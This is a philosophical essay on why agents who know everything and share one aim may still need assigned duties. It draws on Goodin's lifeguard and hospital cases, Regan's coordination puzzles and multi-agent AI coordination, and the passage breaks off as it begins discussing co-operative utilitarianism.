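# Why well-informed agents may still need assigned responsibilities

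## What is assigned responsibility, and what would unlimited knowledge remove?

An agent has an assigned responsibility when it is given a share of a duty that everyone has. Lifeguards are the usual example. Anybody who can save a drowning swimmer ought to do it, but if a town has appointed a lifeguard, the rescue falls to the lifeguard first. The idea comes from moral and political philosophy, where it helps explain why doctors owe more to their own patients than to other people's, and governments more to their own citizens than to foreigners. The political philosopher Robert Goodin named it in 1988.

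Much of the usual case for dividing up duties rests on human weaknesses. People know little about strangers, they tire, and they love some people more than others. It is less obvious whether agents without these weaknesses, who knew all the facts and wanted the same outcome, would still have reason to divide up duties.

### General and special duties

A general duty is a duty that everyone has towards everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of a bar customer who knows that someone has poisoned the drink of the stranger on the next stool. The customer ought to warn the stranger. Sitting close and knowing about the poison matter only because they make a warning possible, and anyone else in that seat with the same knowledge would have the same duty.

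A special duty is a duty that one agent has towards a particular person, group or task. Suppose the customer has also promised a friend to remind her, whenever she starts to drink, that she has given up alcohol for Lent. Another customer who knew she had given up alcohol would not have that duty, because it comes from the promise.

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, took the terms "general duties" and "special duties" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and set out to reconcile them. Most modern moral theories count everyone's interests equally, which makes special duties look like favouritism. Goodin argued that special duties are "distributed general duties", meaning general duties that a moral community assigns to particular agents. On this account a special duty has no moral force of its own. The lifeguard must swim out because everyone ought to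 help people who are drowning, and the appointment only settles who goes.

Two things follow. The first is that a special duty can give way, at least at the margins or in exceptional circumstances, when the general duty behind it points elsewhere. The second is a gap that Goodin himself noted. General duties do not always tell us who in particular should carry them out, and where they leave that open, some further principle, often a largely arbitrary one, has to name the agent. (Sometimes no such principle is necessary. If a single person is on the beach, the facts have already picked out the rescuer, and there is nothing to assign.)

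Many philosophers think this account leaves out what is special about special duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls duties of Goodin's sort "derivatively special", and illustrates the problem with a choice between giving some amount of good to a friend and giving slightly more to a stranger. If care for friends is only a means of doing good in general, the stranger should get the help, provided that doing so causes no harm in the longer run. On the common-sense view, the friend should get it, because the friendship is a reason in itself. A defender of the argument from assignment can accept that friendship or a promise creates duties of its own and still claim that some special duties exist because someone had to divide up the work. But the defender then has to explain which special duties this claim covers, and can't simply assume that everything people feel they owe their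 families is a share of a larger duty.

### Three ways for help to go wrong

Helpers who divide nothing up can fail in several ways, even when all of them are willing.

Agents can duplicate each other's work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead AI program that splits a question among several others. Early versions of the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, one program investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others investigated 2025 supply chains. The second of those two added little, and some other part of the question went unresearched.

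They can also neglect the job. Two neighbours hear a smoke alarm in the empty house between them, and each assumes the other has called the fire brigade. Neither is callous, and each has a sensible reason not to call, since one call is enough.

Interference is often worse than duplication, since the extra help undoes the help already there. On Goodin's beach, hundreds of rescuers who all swim out at once get in each other's way, and some of them drown. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a group of AI programs write a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run. Anthropic reports that when they tried it on Linux, a very large piece of software, each program would hit the same bug, fix it, and then overwrite the others' fixes.

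Telling everyone to try harder does not cure these failures, because greater willingness to help reduces neglect but increases duplication and interference, while greater restraint does the reverse. If both neighbours worry about neglect, both will ring, and if every swimmer worries about a crush in the water, they may all stay on the sand. Each helper lacks a reason to act that the others do not share at the same moment, and appointing one of them gives that person such a reason.

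### The test of removing a limit

Writers on special duties have offered many reasons for concentrating each agent's efforts on a few people or tasks. Some are limit-based reasons, which would no longer apply if agents knew more, reasoned faster or cared equally about everyone. Others are coordination reasons, which come from the way agents' actions combine and would still apply without those limits.

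Some arguments for favouring particular people clearly depend on human limits. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, defended favouring friends and family on the grounds that people can better predict how their actions will affect a small and familiar group. An agent with equally good foresight about strangers would not have this reason. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that natural affection guides people to do good to those around them, and that stifling it would leave little to counter selfishness. His argument would not apply to an agent who already cared equally about everyone.

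Sidgwick also pointed out that people come to expect affection from those close to them and are hurt when they don't get it. Improving the helper doesn't change this, because the expectation belongs to the person being helped. The result of the test therefore depends on whose limits one removes. A perfectly impartial nurse among ordinary patients would still have a reason to keep up the attachments they rely on.

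Goodin gave his own list of reasons, and unlimited knowledge would remove some of them but not others. One is that information is lumpy, by which he meant that doing a good job for someone requires a great deal of detail about that person's case, and nobody can absorb that much about many cases at once. This is plainly a limit-based reason, since a doctor who could hold every patient's history in mind would lose nothing by having the whole hospital as patients, at least as far as information is concerned.

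Unlimited knowledge would remove only part of the gain from specialisation. Some of the gain comes from practice, which an agent who could master any skill at once would not need. But however much an agent knows, it cannot be at both ends of a beach at once. Several agents must therefore do different things, though this does not show that anyone has to assign them their tasks, since they might spread out unprompted.

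Goodin's remaining reason is that some processes, such as adversarial trials and the development of children, presuppose a champion for each person. The trial example looks limit-based, because a court that already knew the truth would have little use for rival advocates. The example of children probably is not. If children need one or two adults who are particularly theirs, a better-informed adult would learn of this need but could not remove it. This is not mainly a coordination reason either, because the need would exist even with a single adult in the world. The two categories therefore do not cover every reason people give for special duties.

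Interference seems to pass the test most clearly. People on a beach who all know the currents, swim equally well and care only that the swimmer lives will still collide if they all go in. Passing the test doesn't make a reason more important, though. Scarce attention may be a stronger reason than interference for giving human patients their own doctors, even though it would not apply to an agent with attention to spare.

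### What there is to know

Whether interference really passes depends on which of three grades of knowledge "knowing all the facts" includes. An agent may know facts about the world, such as where the swimmer is and which way the tide runs. It may know the other agents' aims and abilities, for example that they too want the swimmer saved and can swim. And it may know what the others will do.

Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on everyone's choices, makes much the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) separates uncertainty about the structure of a game (who is playing, which actions they can take, what each outcome is worth to them) from "strategic uncertainty", which is uncertainty about what the other players will do. Its first example shows that a player can have the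 second kind without the first. Ann chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right, and neither sees the other's choice. Each gets 1 if the result is up and left or down and right, and 0 otherwise. Ann can know all these payoffs, and know that Bob knows them, and still not know which action to choose. Her best choice is up if Bob goes left and down if he goes right, and the payoffs give her no reason to expect one more than the other.

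With knowledge of the third grade, she would know at once what to do. So would the two neighbours, since whoever knew that the other was not going to ring would ring. The coordination reason is therefore only as secure as the claim that well-informed agents can lack this knowledge, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone can have it before anyone has chosen. After the choices are made, what Bob did is a fact about the world like any other, so knowing it raises no puzzle.

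On one view there is no puzzle beforehand either. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote that other agents' acts are, "like chance events, natural disasters and acts of God", simply facts about an uncertain world, which a player can believe more or less strongly. He was describing how a rational player should treat other people's choices, and did not claim that anyone could foresee them all. But if Bob's choice is the same kind of fact as tomorrow's weather, it is natural to think that a good enough forecaster could predict it. Strategic uncertainty would then be one more limit on knowledge, and the coordination reason would be a limit-based reason.

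The reply is that Bob's choice, unlike the weather, depends on what he expects Ann to do, and she is still trying to work out what he will do, so there may not yet be anything for her to know. If that is right, unlimited knowledge of the first two grades removes Jackson's reason and Goodin's point about information but does not solve Ann's problem.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with some independence. Today it is usually a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as web search, until it judges the task finished. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

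Among people, limit-based and coordination reasons for assigning responsibility nearly always occur together. If a hospital didn't assign patients to particular doctors, the doctors would have too much to remember and would be confused about who was doing what, and it would be hard to tell how much of the damage came from each problem. The two kinds of reason are easier to separate in AI agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to copy and that developers can give different agents exactly the same goal. People seldom share a goal that fully, since even team-mates who both want to win may each want to score the winning point.

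Developers already run groups of this kind. In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them shared a forum for coordinating. The agents were far from all-knowing, but they had no rival employers or families, and they could write to each other at any time. This brings them closer to the philosopher's well-informed helpers with a common aim than any human team is likely to get.

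Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that failures among agents with the same goal will tend to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, except where sending messages takes too many resources or decisions must be made in a split second. They add that agents built from the same underlying model may understand each other more easily. This seriously challenges the coordination reason for assigning responsibilities, because it suggests that these failures come mostly from limited communication and skill and are not a permanent feature of acting together.

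Similarity between agents also has a disadvantage. In the compiler project, according to InfoQ (2026), Carlini did not use an agent to assign work and let each agent decide what to do. The agents mostly took up the "next most obvious" problem, and a problem that is obvious to one copy of a model is likely to be obvious to another.

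## What do Goodin's lifeguard and hospital cases show?

On a crowded beach, too, the obvious action is the same for everyone, and Goodin based his case for assigned responsibility on what would happen if everyone took it. He started with a beach where only one person can help, then changed the facts step by step.

Goodin wanted a new account because the usual ones fit badly with how governments may treat their own citizens. On one account, a special relationship strengthens duties people already have. On another, it creates new duties, as signing a lease obliges a landlord to let the tenant live in her house. Both imply that citizens should get better treatment than foreigners in every respect, yet a government may conscript its citizens, or divert a river they depend on, when it may not do these things to people abroad. Both accounts could explain this by treating a country as a club whose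 members bear burdens for each other's benefit. Goodin rejected this solution because such a club would have no reason to keep members who could never contribute, such as some people born with severe disabilities. He instead supposed that all duties are fundamentally general, and asked how anyone would carry them out.

### One bystander, then hundreds

The first case starts from a rule that if only one person can rescue a drowning swimmer, that person must do it. If you are the only one who can, the rule applies to you in particular, though nobody chose you for the job. Goodin calls this way of picking out an agent "quasi-naturalistic" because the facts of the situation determine who must act.

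In the second case, hundreds of people are watching. Nobody is conspicuously closer or a conspicuously stronger swimmer than the rest, and nobody is related to the person in the water. Goodin rules out any such difference because it might have determined who the rescuer should be. If everyone tries to help at once, several people will probably drown instead of one.

Read literally, the rule from the first case applies to nobody here, because any of the hundreds could save the swimmer and so none of them is the only one who can. It would be absurd if the swimmer had a weaker claim to rescue on a full beach than on one with a single bystander, so the duty on the full beach must take another form, roughly that the people there ought to ensure that one of them carries out the rescue. Goodin doesn't restate the rule for the beach, but later in the article he describes the duty to take in refugees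 this way, as a responsibility of all states together and of no state in particular. Such a duty doesn't yet settle what any one bather should do, because whether swimming out helps to fulfil it depends on who else is swimming out.

The third case adds a lifeguard to the same beach. Nobody is naturally singled out as the rescuer, as before, but society has now appointed one, so the general duty of rescue passes to the lifeguard as a special duty. To prevent the crush, the appointment must give the lifeguard a reason to go in and several hundred other people a reason to stay out. Goodin later argued for the second effect separately, in an abstract for a colloquium at Stockholm University that proposed a general duty to let others do their duty.

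In a footnote to the lifeguard case, Goodin discusses why towns post lifeguards on crowded beaches. The standard explanation is that more people there are likely to need rescuing. Goodin accepts this but adds that a crowded beach also has more need of an "obvious" rescuer, to keep uncoordinated helpers from harming each other. Usually both reasons apply, but one can apply without the other. If two hundred off-duty lifeguards are at a picnic and one child needs rescuing from the sea, there is hardly any reason to hire another strong swimmer, but the danger of a crush is great, so everyone needs to know which of them will go. A lifeguard in ordinary clothes whom nobody recognises would add a capable rescuer to a crowded beach but would not keep the others out of the water.

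### Why the duty follows the appointment

Goodin claims that a lifeguard's special responsibility comes wholly from being appointed and "not at all from any facts about why", even though towns choose lifeguards mostly for how well they swim. The rescue is the lifeguard's responsibility even if the best swimmer in the county is sunbathing nearby.

Separating the lifeguard's duty from the reasons for it can make sense even though lifeguards are appointed to save swimmers, as some invented numbers help to explain. Suppose the lifeguard would save the drowning swimmer eight times in ten and the champion swimmer sunbathing nearby would do so nine times in ten, but if both went they would collide and succeed only six times in ten. The best outcome is for the champion to go alone. But once the lifeguard is running, unless she can get him to stop, she can only leave him to it or join him, and joining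 him makes things worse. She should therefore stay where she is, even though she knows she is the better swimmer.

If the lifeguard is drunk, and a bystander's help would raise the chance of a successful rescue from one in ten to four in ten, the bystander should help. This matches the exception Goodin allows for "clear and gross incompetence". Short of that, he thinks it is almost always better to get out of the lifeguard's way. The town can give a poor lifeguard's job to someone else, but it should do so in another forum, presumably a council meeting, rather than during a rescue. Goodin compares this arrangement to indirect consequentialism, the view that people often produce the best results by keeping to rules or roles chosen for their results, instead of working out the best action each time.

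The example is complicated by the fact that a real lifeguard has usually signed a contract and is paid. If the contract also requires her to rake the sand every morning, she has a duty to rake it, although there is no general duty to rake beaches. That duty is like the landlord's, and a critic could say that her duty to rescue people comes from the contract as well. A case without a contract tests this objection. There is no lifeguard, and somebody points to a woman in a red cap and shouts, so that everyone hears, that she should go. She has promised nothing and nobody is paying her. But if she can swim, it seems that she now ought to go and that the man beside her ought not to, which supports Goodin. It also suggests that an appointment needn't involve much institutional structure.

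### Doctors and lawyers

Goodin's other main example is a hospital. He says patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor divides his or her time equally among all the hospital's patients. He adds that some doctors are better than others, so it matters which one a patient gets, but that "any one is better than all at once".

Assigning each patient to one doctor leaves more time for care because only that doctor has to read the patient's notes. Suppose ten doctors each work eight hours and have a hundred patients between them, and a doctor needs four minutes to read a patient's notes. If every doctor sees every patient, each patient gets ten visits of just under five minutes, or 48 minutes in all. Reading the notes takes 40 of those minutes, which leaves eight for care. If each doctor takes ten patients instead, each patient gets a single 48-minute visit, with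 44 minutes left for care after the doctor has read the notes.

This calculation illustrates the lumpiness of information, and the difference would disappear with unlimited knowledge. Doctors who already knew every case would spend no time on notes, so the patient would get 48 minutes either way. But they would still have to walk between beds and wash their hands, and ten short visits involve ten times as much of that as one long visit. They could also interfere with each other. Two doctors at the same bedside, each with a perfect grasp of the case, might both order a full dose of the same drug before either knew what the other was ordering. The bathers face the same problem, and extra medical knowledge won't help the doctors avoid it.

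In his courtroom example, Goodin says that a defendant is better off with one advocate than with a different lawyer from a common pool at each court date. These lawyers appear one after another, so they can't collide as rescuers can, but each new lawyer has to learn the case and may contradict what the last one said. A lawyer who knew everything would know her predecessor's line of defence and could continue it. Unlimited knowledge would therefore remove most of the reason for having a single advocate, but it would leave some of the reason for having a single doctor and nearly all of the reason for having a single lifeguard.

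### Goodin's reasons among agents who know everything

Goodin does not assume that anyone has unlimited knowledge. Scarce attention is one of his reasons for assigning responsibility, and in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), which reprints the article, he remarked that a person who tried to calculate the best act in every case would have no time left to act. The beach case comes close to assuming full knowledge because everyone can see the swimmer and knows that he needs help. But using it to argue about perfectly informed agents takes the argument further than Goodin did.

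Of Goodin's four reasons for assigning responsibilities, only interference between helpers would still apply in full if agents had unlimited knowledge. Specialisation and the need for an advocate would still apply in part, though neither is in itself a coordination reason. The lumpiness of information would no longer apply.

Both of these reasons still lead indirectly to a coordination problem. If moving between beds takes time or effort, each doctor has a reason to concentrate on a few patients, but many ways of dividing the patients would be equally good, and the doctors have to end up with the same one. Likewise, if a child needs one devoted adult and any of several relatives would do, they have to settle which of them it will be, and each might hold back in the belief that another will step forward. So a reason for concentrating effort can create a need for coordination even if the reason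 itself is not about coordination. The case for assigning responsibilities is therefore broader than the lifeguard case alone suggests, because well-informed agents could stop caring who did what only if their knowledge removed every reason for concentrating effort, not just the one about information.

One objection narrows the case. Goodin said that nobody on the beach was *conspicuously* closer or stronger, and people can judge such things only roughly. Agents who knew everything would see that one bather was slightly nearer and another had slightly better lungs. Since they all care only about saving the swimmer, they could combine these facts into a single chance of success for each bather, and one bather's chance would nearly always be the highest. More knowledge would then make Goodin's second case rarer, because the agents could identify a natural rescuer where people could not.

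The objection is serious, but it requires the bathers to know about more than swimming. A slightly better chance of making the rescue settles who should go only if everyone treats it as decisive and expects the others to do the same. If some bathers think the rest will leave the rescue to whoever is nearest, and others think they will leave it to whoever is strongest, two people may go in, and the harm from the crush far outweighs the tiny advantage of sending the better rescuer. Some agents can also be exactly tied. No two people are exactly alike, but copies of one program running on identical machines can be, and then there is no best candidate among them.

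### Shared money and exclusive duties

Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes on human rights, reached a similar view by a different argument in *Mediating Duties* (1988), which appeared in the same journal issue as Goodin's article. He began with the difference between duties not to harm and duties to provide. Everyone can have a duty not to harm anyone, because a person can refrain from harming all other people at once. But although all children have a right to food, this doesn't mean that every adult has a duty to feed every child, which hardly anyone could afford. People therefore have to divide the work of providing, with some responsible for one group and some for another.

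Shue starts from the fact that even a perfectly informed and impartial adult has only one income. Limited means create a coordination problem even when there is enough for everyone. Suppose a hundred adults can each feed one child, and there are a hundred hungry children. If every adult picks a child at random, about 37 children on average will get nothing, while others get two or more meals. This can happen even if the adults know all about every child's hunger. Shue himself argued that individual contributions make very little difference unless someone organises them, and that institutions can make them far more effective.

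Goodin wrote that he and Shue were following broadly the same strategy, but they differ over how arbitrary an assignment may be. Shue wanted one "that is not arbitrary" and yet does not depend on a "hopeless quest for prior connections" between helper and helped. He thought geography a poor basis for it now that technology lets people help others far away. Goodin was more willing to accept arbitrariness, and observed that people mostly belong to one country or another through historical accident and convention. Goodin seems right about coordination, because when many divisions of the work are equally good, only an arbitrary choice can decide between them. But an assignment also places burdens on someone. If a town gave the same woman the lifeguard's job every summer without paying her, she would have a complaint even if the rescues went well. Shue's demand is easiest to defend as a demand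 for fairness to the people who do the work.

An assignment must also specify what the work is. Goodin's example is the duty to give one's children a "healthful diet", which makes clear who is responsible but not what they have to provide. Without that detail, two agents who know which children are theirs can still disagree about which meals each must provide.

Goodin's earlier work described special duties as more exclusive than they are in the beach case. In *The Possibility of Special Duties*, Pettit and Goodin (1986) wrote that in common-sense morality such a duty engages only the agent who has it: "It is that agent's alone." It may also require her to provide a benefit that matters less than what others lose as a result. This description fits a promise to a friend better than a lifeguard's duty. The lifeguard's task is hers alone while she is doing it, but on the 1988 account the underlying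 duty still belongs to everyone, so it can fall back on the others if she fails. She may favour the swimmers on her own stretch of beach only because dividing the beach makes swimmers in general safer.

### Jackson's police

Jackson's example about dividing up work supports a different conclusion from the one he drew about foresight. Police looking after a crowd can scatter through it, each helping wherever help seems useful, or they can each take a sector. The sector plan may serve everyone better, even though scattering looks more impartial because no officer gives priority to any part of the crowd. An officer who follows the sector plan need not think that the people in her sector matter more than the rest.

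Sectors help partly because officers have limited knowledge. An officer who stays in one place learns where the exits are and who has been drinking, and she would lose nothing by moving around if she already knew this about the whole ground. But sectors would still help if every officer could see everything. If two fights broke out at opposite ends, all the officers might run to the larger one and leave the smaller one unattended. An officer who foresees this and runs to the smaller one may find that the others have done the same. With sectors, each officer knows where to go. So Jackson's stated reason for favouring friends and family, that people can better predict how to help them, depends on limited knowledge, but part of the advantage of sectors in his police example does not.

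That part probably doesn't apply to friends and family. Someone plans police sectors so that together they cover the whole area, but nobody plans friendships, so a popular person may have twenty people looking out for her while her neighbour has none. This is a bad way to divide up the general duty to help. A 2003 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber described Jackson as making bold claims about "the moral efficiency of everyone looking after their own friends and family", but given cases like the neighbour's, it is hard to see how the claim could hold everywhere.

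The post offered a neater case, in which two children are at very mild risk of drowning while a parent of each stands on the shore. It held that, other things being equal, there is some reason for each parent to rescue her own child. Coordination explains part of this, because both children will be safe if the parents go to different children, and parenthood gives them an easy way to decide who goes to whom. But it does not explain why each should go to her own, since a rule that each parent saves the other's child would work just as well if both knew of it. Anyone who thinks the swapped rescue is worse, even though the children are equally safe, must have a reason other than coordination.

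Smith (2009), in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, removed the uncertainty that Jackson's argument relies on. Bloggs can give $100 to either his child or a stranger. He gives it to his child, even though he believes that the stranger would gain slightly more and that the consequences are otherwise identical. Better foresight about his own child can't justify this choice, because Smith has stipulated what Bloggs believes about both of them. Coordination can't justify it either, because Bloggs is the only giver.

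## How can fully informed agents with one aim still fail together?

Bloggs would face a coordination problem if a second giver were choosing at the same time. In the simplest rescue version of this problem, Ruth and Sam are on a beach, with one swimmer drowning to the left and another to the right. Each rescuer can save either swimmer but has time to reach only one. Both can see all this, and both want as many people as possible to live. The table gives the number of swimmers who survive.

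| | Sam goes left | Sam goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth goes left** | 1 | 2 |
| **Ruth goes right** | 2 | 1 |

Two of the four combinations save both swimmers. Ruth should go wherever Sam doesn't, but like Ann in her game with Bob, she can know the whole table without knowing which way to go. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) discussed a similar table with two equally good outcomes and two bad ones. He wrote that if the choice is between something like pushing a button and not pushing it, there is "no basis for a prediction", and two people who reach a good outcome have just been lucky.

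### The regress of prediction

To predict where Sam will go, Ruth has to work out what he expects her to do, because he will go wherever he expects her not to go. That depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on. If she guesses that he will go right, she should go left, and if he foresees this, he should go right, which confirms her guess. The same reasoning would also confirm a guess that he will go left.

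Making the facts common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on, doesn't help. Ruth then knows that Sam knows that she knows the table, but the table still gives no reason to prefer either of the two good combinations. If she instead assumes that Sam is equally likely to go left or right, each of her own choices would save one and a half swimmers on average.

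Hayward (2023) argues in *Doing Our Best* that what other people think they ought to do affects what they will do, so moral reasons "partly shape the world to which we are reacting".

### Doing what is best given what others do

From the 1960s to the 1980s, philosophers discussed this problem mainly as a difficulty for act utilitarianism. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, used a standard statement of the theory: an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences in the circumstances. The circumstances include whatever other people do. Until Sam acts, the theory therefore implies only that Ruth should go left if he goes right and go right if he goes left. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* concludes more generally that the principle of utility gives no individual agent "any definite responsibility", because the outcome of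 each choice depends on so many other agents.

D. H. Hodgson went further in 1967, arguing that well-informed and perfectly rational act utilitarians could not even benefit from talking to each other. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, the argument begins with the premises that telling the truth is valuable because people expect it, and that perfect act utilitarians would tell the truth only when doing so had the best consequences. Suppose Ruth shouts that she is going left. The shout helps only if Sam believes it, and he has reason to believe it only if he expects her to be truthful. But her only reason to be truthful is that he will believe her. If he were going to assume the opposite of whatever she said, a lie would work just as well.

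The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1972 that Hodgson had tacitly limited his utilitarians' knowledge to his own description of the case. Real speakers know more, including that people who shout "left" usually mean left. Regan thought that Hodgson's critics had refuted him, but he noted that they had shown only that act utilitarians *can* coordinate by speaking. Whether they succeed depends on further facts, such as whether they are already in the habit of believing each other. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* is more sceptical, and objects that utilitarians who hope to rely on shared rules of thumb must first find a way to agree on anything. Lewis's reply seems right about people, but it depends on information about how these particular agents behave. Ruth and Sam could lack that information even if they knew everything about the swimmers and about each other's aims.

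### When everyone does the right thing and the result is poor

Ruth and Sam save both swimmers if each does what is best given the other's act, but in some cases agents can meet that condition and still miss the best joint result. In Regan's main example, two people called Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence the other. If both push, the result is worth 10 units, and if neither pushes, it is worth 6. If only one pushes, it is worth nothing. Suppose neither pushes. Given that the other didn't push, each would have made things worse by pushing. Both have therefore done what act utilitarianism requires, but the result is 4 units worse than if both had pushed.

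Regan called act utilitarianism "indeterminate" because in cases like this everyone can satisfy it in more than one way, and some ways have better results than others. Allan Gibbard had described a case with this structure in 1965, and *What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz 2016) illustrates it with two industrialists who each have a stock of a chemical. If both release the chemical, it harmlessly reverses global warming. If both refuse, warming continues and millions die. If only one releases it, the damage is far worse than if both refuse. If each is determined to refuse whatever the other does, each is doing the best they can given the other's choice.

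Parfit's diagnosis was that each of them acts rightly although they act wrongly together. When Whiff asks what he should do, Poof's act is one of the circumstances, but when they ask what they should do together, it is one of the things they are choosing. This explains what has gone wrong but doesn't tell Whiff what to do when he can't see Poof's hand. (Regan's own remedy was a theory that tells each agent to find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do its part in the best plan for that group.)

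Sharing a single aim rules out some kinds of failure. Regan proved that whenever a group produces the best result it can, each member is doing what is best given what the others do. If one member could improve the result by changing only her own act, it would not have been the best possible. A group whose members all follow the rule of doing what is best given what the others do can therefore always achieve its best result, but it may also end up with a worse one.

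A shared aim also rules out the prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, each party has an act that serves it best whatever the others do, but if they all choose that act, they all end up worse off than they could have been. If people with a single aim faced such a dilemma, we could start from the better outcome and switch them, one at a time, to the act that is best whatever the others do. No switch could make the result worse by their shared standard, so the final outcome would be at least as good as the first, which contradicts the definition of the dilemma. This argument doesn't rule out failure for Whiff and Poof, because neither has an act that is best whatever the other does.

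### How much knowledge would be enough?

Regan takes another case from Gerald Barnes, in which a thousand people live under a dictator. If 500 rise up at the same time, the dictator will fall. If fewer do, they will fail and be executed. The secret police will kill anyone who tries to organise a rising in advance. When nobody rebels, everyone satisfies act utilitarianism, since a person who rebelled alone would die without bringing down the dictator.

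Jan Narveson, who defended act utilitarianism, answered that somebody should set an example by "dashing through the city streets with gun in hand". Regan pointed out that this is right only if enough other people would follow. Selfish people might not, so Regan let Narveson assume that everyone wants the best result. People might still stay indoors if each thought the others were selfish, so Regan also let him assume that everyone knows about everyone's motives. Regan kept granting such assumptions until it was common knowledge that everyone was well motivated and understood the consequences of every combination of acts. Even then, he argued, it would not follow that anyone knew what the others would do.

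His reason was that we can predict what someone will do from her aims and knowledge only if one act is best for her whatever the others do. We can predict what a parent alone with a choking child will do, but not what a would-be rebel will do, because her best act depends on what the other 999 do. Regan suspected that Narveson simply found it obvious that such people would rise up, and many readers will too. But if they would, it is because of something about them that isn't in Regan's list of what they know.

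### Leaving it to chance

Agents with nothing to tell them apart could each act at random. Regan credits J. J. C. Smart with suggesting that in some of these cases every agent should randomise, using whatever probability would be best for all of them to use. For Ruth and Sam, the best each can do is toss a coin. Half the time they will go different ways and save both swimmers, and otherwise they will save only one, for an average of one and a half. Regan objected to Smart's suggestion, in a slightly different case, that the expected result falls short of the best one.

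In larger groups the shortfall can be severe. Suppose 100 people are watching one swimmer, and the rescue works only if exactly one of them goes in. Each goes in with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that a particular person goes in alone is *p* multiplied by (1 − *p*)^99, the chance that the other 99 stay out. Any of the 100 could be that person, so the chance of a successful rescue is 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99.

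If each person is as likely as not to go in, this number is practically zero, because about fifty of them will. At *p* = 5% it is still only about 3%. It is highest at *p* = 1/100, where exactly one person goes in about 37% of the time. Nobody goes in about 37% of the time, and two or more do about 26% of the time. So even with the best possible odds, a hundred willing and well-informed people fail more often than they succeed. (They are not hesitating for the reasons psychologists have studied in real bystanders, since none of them doubts that the swimmer needs help.)

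Knowing how likely the others are to go in would not help a bystander decide what to do. If each of the other 99 people goes in with probability 1/100, there is about a 37% chance that they all stay out, in which case the rescue succeeds if she goes in. If she stays out, there is the same chance that exactly one of them goes in and the rescue succeeds. The rule of doing what is best given what others do therefore allows her to do either.

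These figures assume that a crush always ruins the rescue. If two or more rescuers still saved the swimmer half the time, the group would do best if each person went in with a probability of about 2%, and the rescue would then succeed about 57% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a single rescuer whom everyone could identify would succeed every time.

The second example is a smaller version of the hundred adults who each picked a hungry child at random. Ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random. The chance that all ten miss a given task is (9/10)^10, or about 35%, so on average about 3.5 tasks are left undone. Six or seven agents could get as much done if the work were properly divided. There are plenty of good divisions, since each agent can be given a different task in 3,628,800 ways. But the agents can choose in ten billion ways, so they will cover all ten tasks only about once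 in 2,800 attempts. Even with twice as many agents, an average of 1.2 tasks would be left undone.

Real agents seldom choose at random. If they have different preferences, they may spread out better than they would by chance, but if they all prefer the same task, they will do worse and leave nine tasks out of ten undone.

### What if they know each other's choices?

One objection is that a good enough forecaster could predict other people's choices. If Ruth knows before she chooses that Sam will go right, her problem is solved. But her knowledge depends on something besides the table that has already settled where he will go. He may have a habit of going right, he may be standing a few steps further along the beach, or the town may have assigned him that stretch of water.

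If nothing of that kind has settled it, Sam goes right only because he knows that Ruth will go left, and she goes left only because she knows that he will go right. These explanations support each other, but so would the explanations for the opposite result, and nothing makes one pair true rather than the other. Regan found a similar difficulty with what he called perfect act-utilitarians, agents guaranteed to do the best thing whatever anyone else does. He argued that if there were two of them, each one's act would seem both to cause the other's and to be caused by it, which he found "very paradoxical".

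Some agents can predict each other perfectly and still fail. Suppose Ruth and Sam are two copies of a computer program that uses no random numbers, and both receive the same description of the beach. Each can be certain that the other will choose the same direction. This would help them greatly if they had to meet, but they have to split up, so one swimmer will predictably drown. Regan gives a case in which two people in exactly the same position satisfy act utilitarianism only if they act differently. To do that, agents in identical positions need something to break the symmetry, such as a name, a rank, a random draw or an appointment.

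The rescuers could also learn from someone else who will go where. Suppose a prophet they both trust announces that Ruth will go left and Sam right. If they were going to do this anyway, something else had already settled their directions. If they would have followed the opposite announcement just as readily, the prophet has in effect assigned their positions, as a beach manager would.

So the objection doesn't show that unlimited knowledge would make coordination unnecessary, because when agents know what the others will do, something has already settled who acts. That could be an assigned responsibility, but it could also be a habit or a random draw whose result everyone can see.

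The order in which people act can also settle who does what. If Ruth starts running before Sam decides, he can see which way she is going and take the other swimmer. The problem remains when both must commit before either can see what the other is doing. It can remain even when they can see each other, if both keep adjusting at the same moment. Two pedestrians who step the same way to avoid a collision, and then both step back, usually get past each other because one reacts more slowly, but two identical machines could go on stepping from side to side indefinitely.

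## Can better reasoning solve the problem without assigning anyone?

Two machines that keep getting in each other's way are each reacting to the other's last move. They would do better if each worked out what the pair should do and then did its own part. Several philosophers and economists have built theories of choice on this idea. If they are right, well-informed agents might not need assigned roles, because each could work out its own.

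### Finding out who is willing

Regan's remedy for Whiff and Poof, which he called co-operative utilitarianism, is the most detailed theory of this kind. Regan wanted to satisfy two demands that he found equally compelling: each person should do the best she can in her own circumstances, and any group should do the best it can as a group. Act utilitarianism meets only the first demand.

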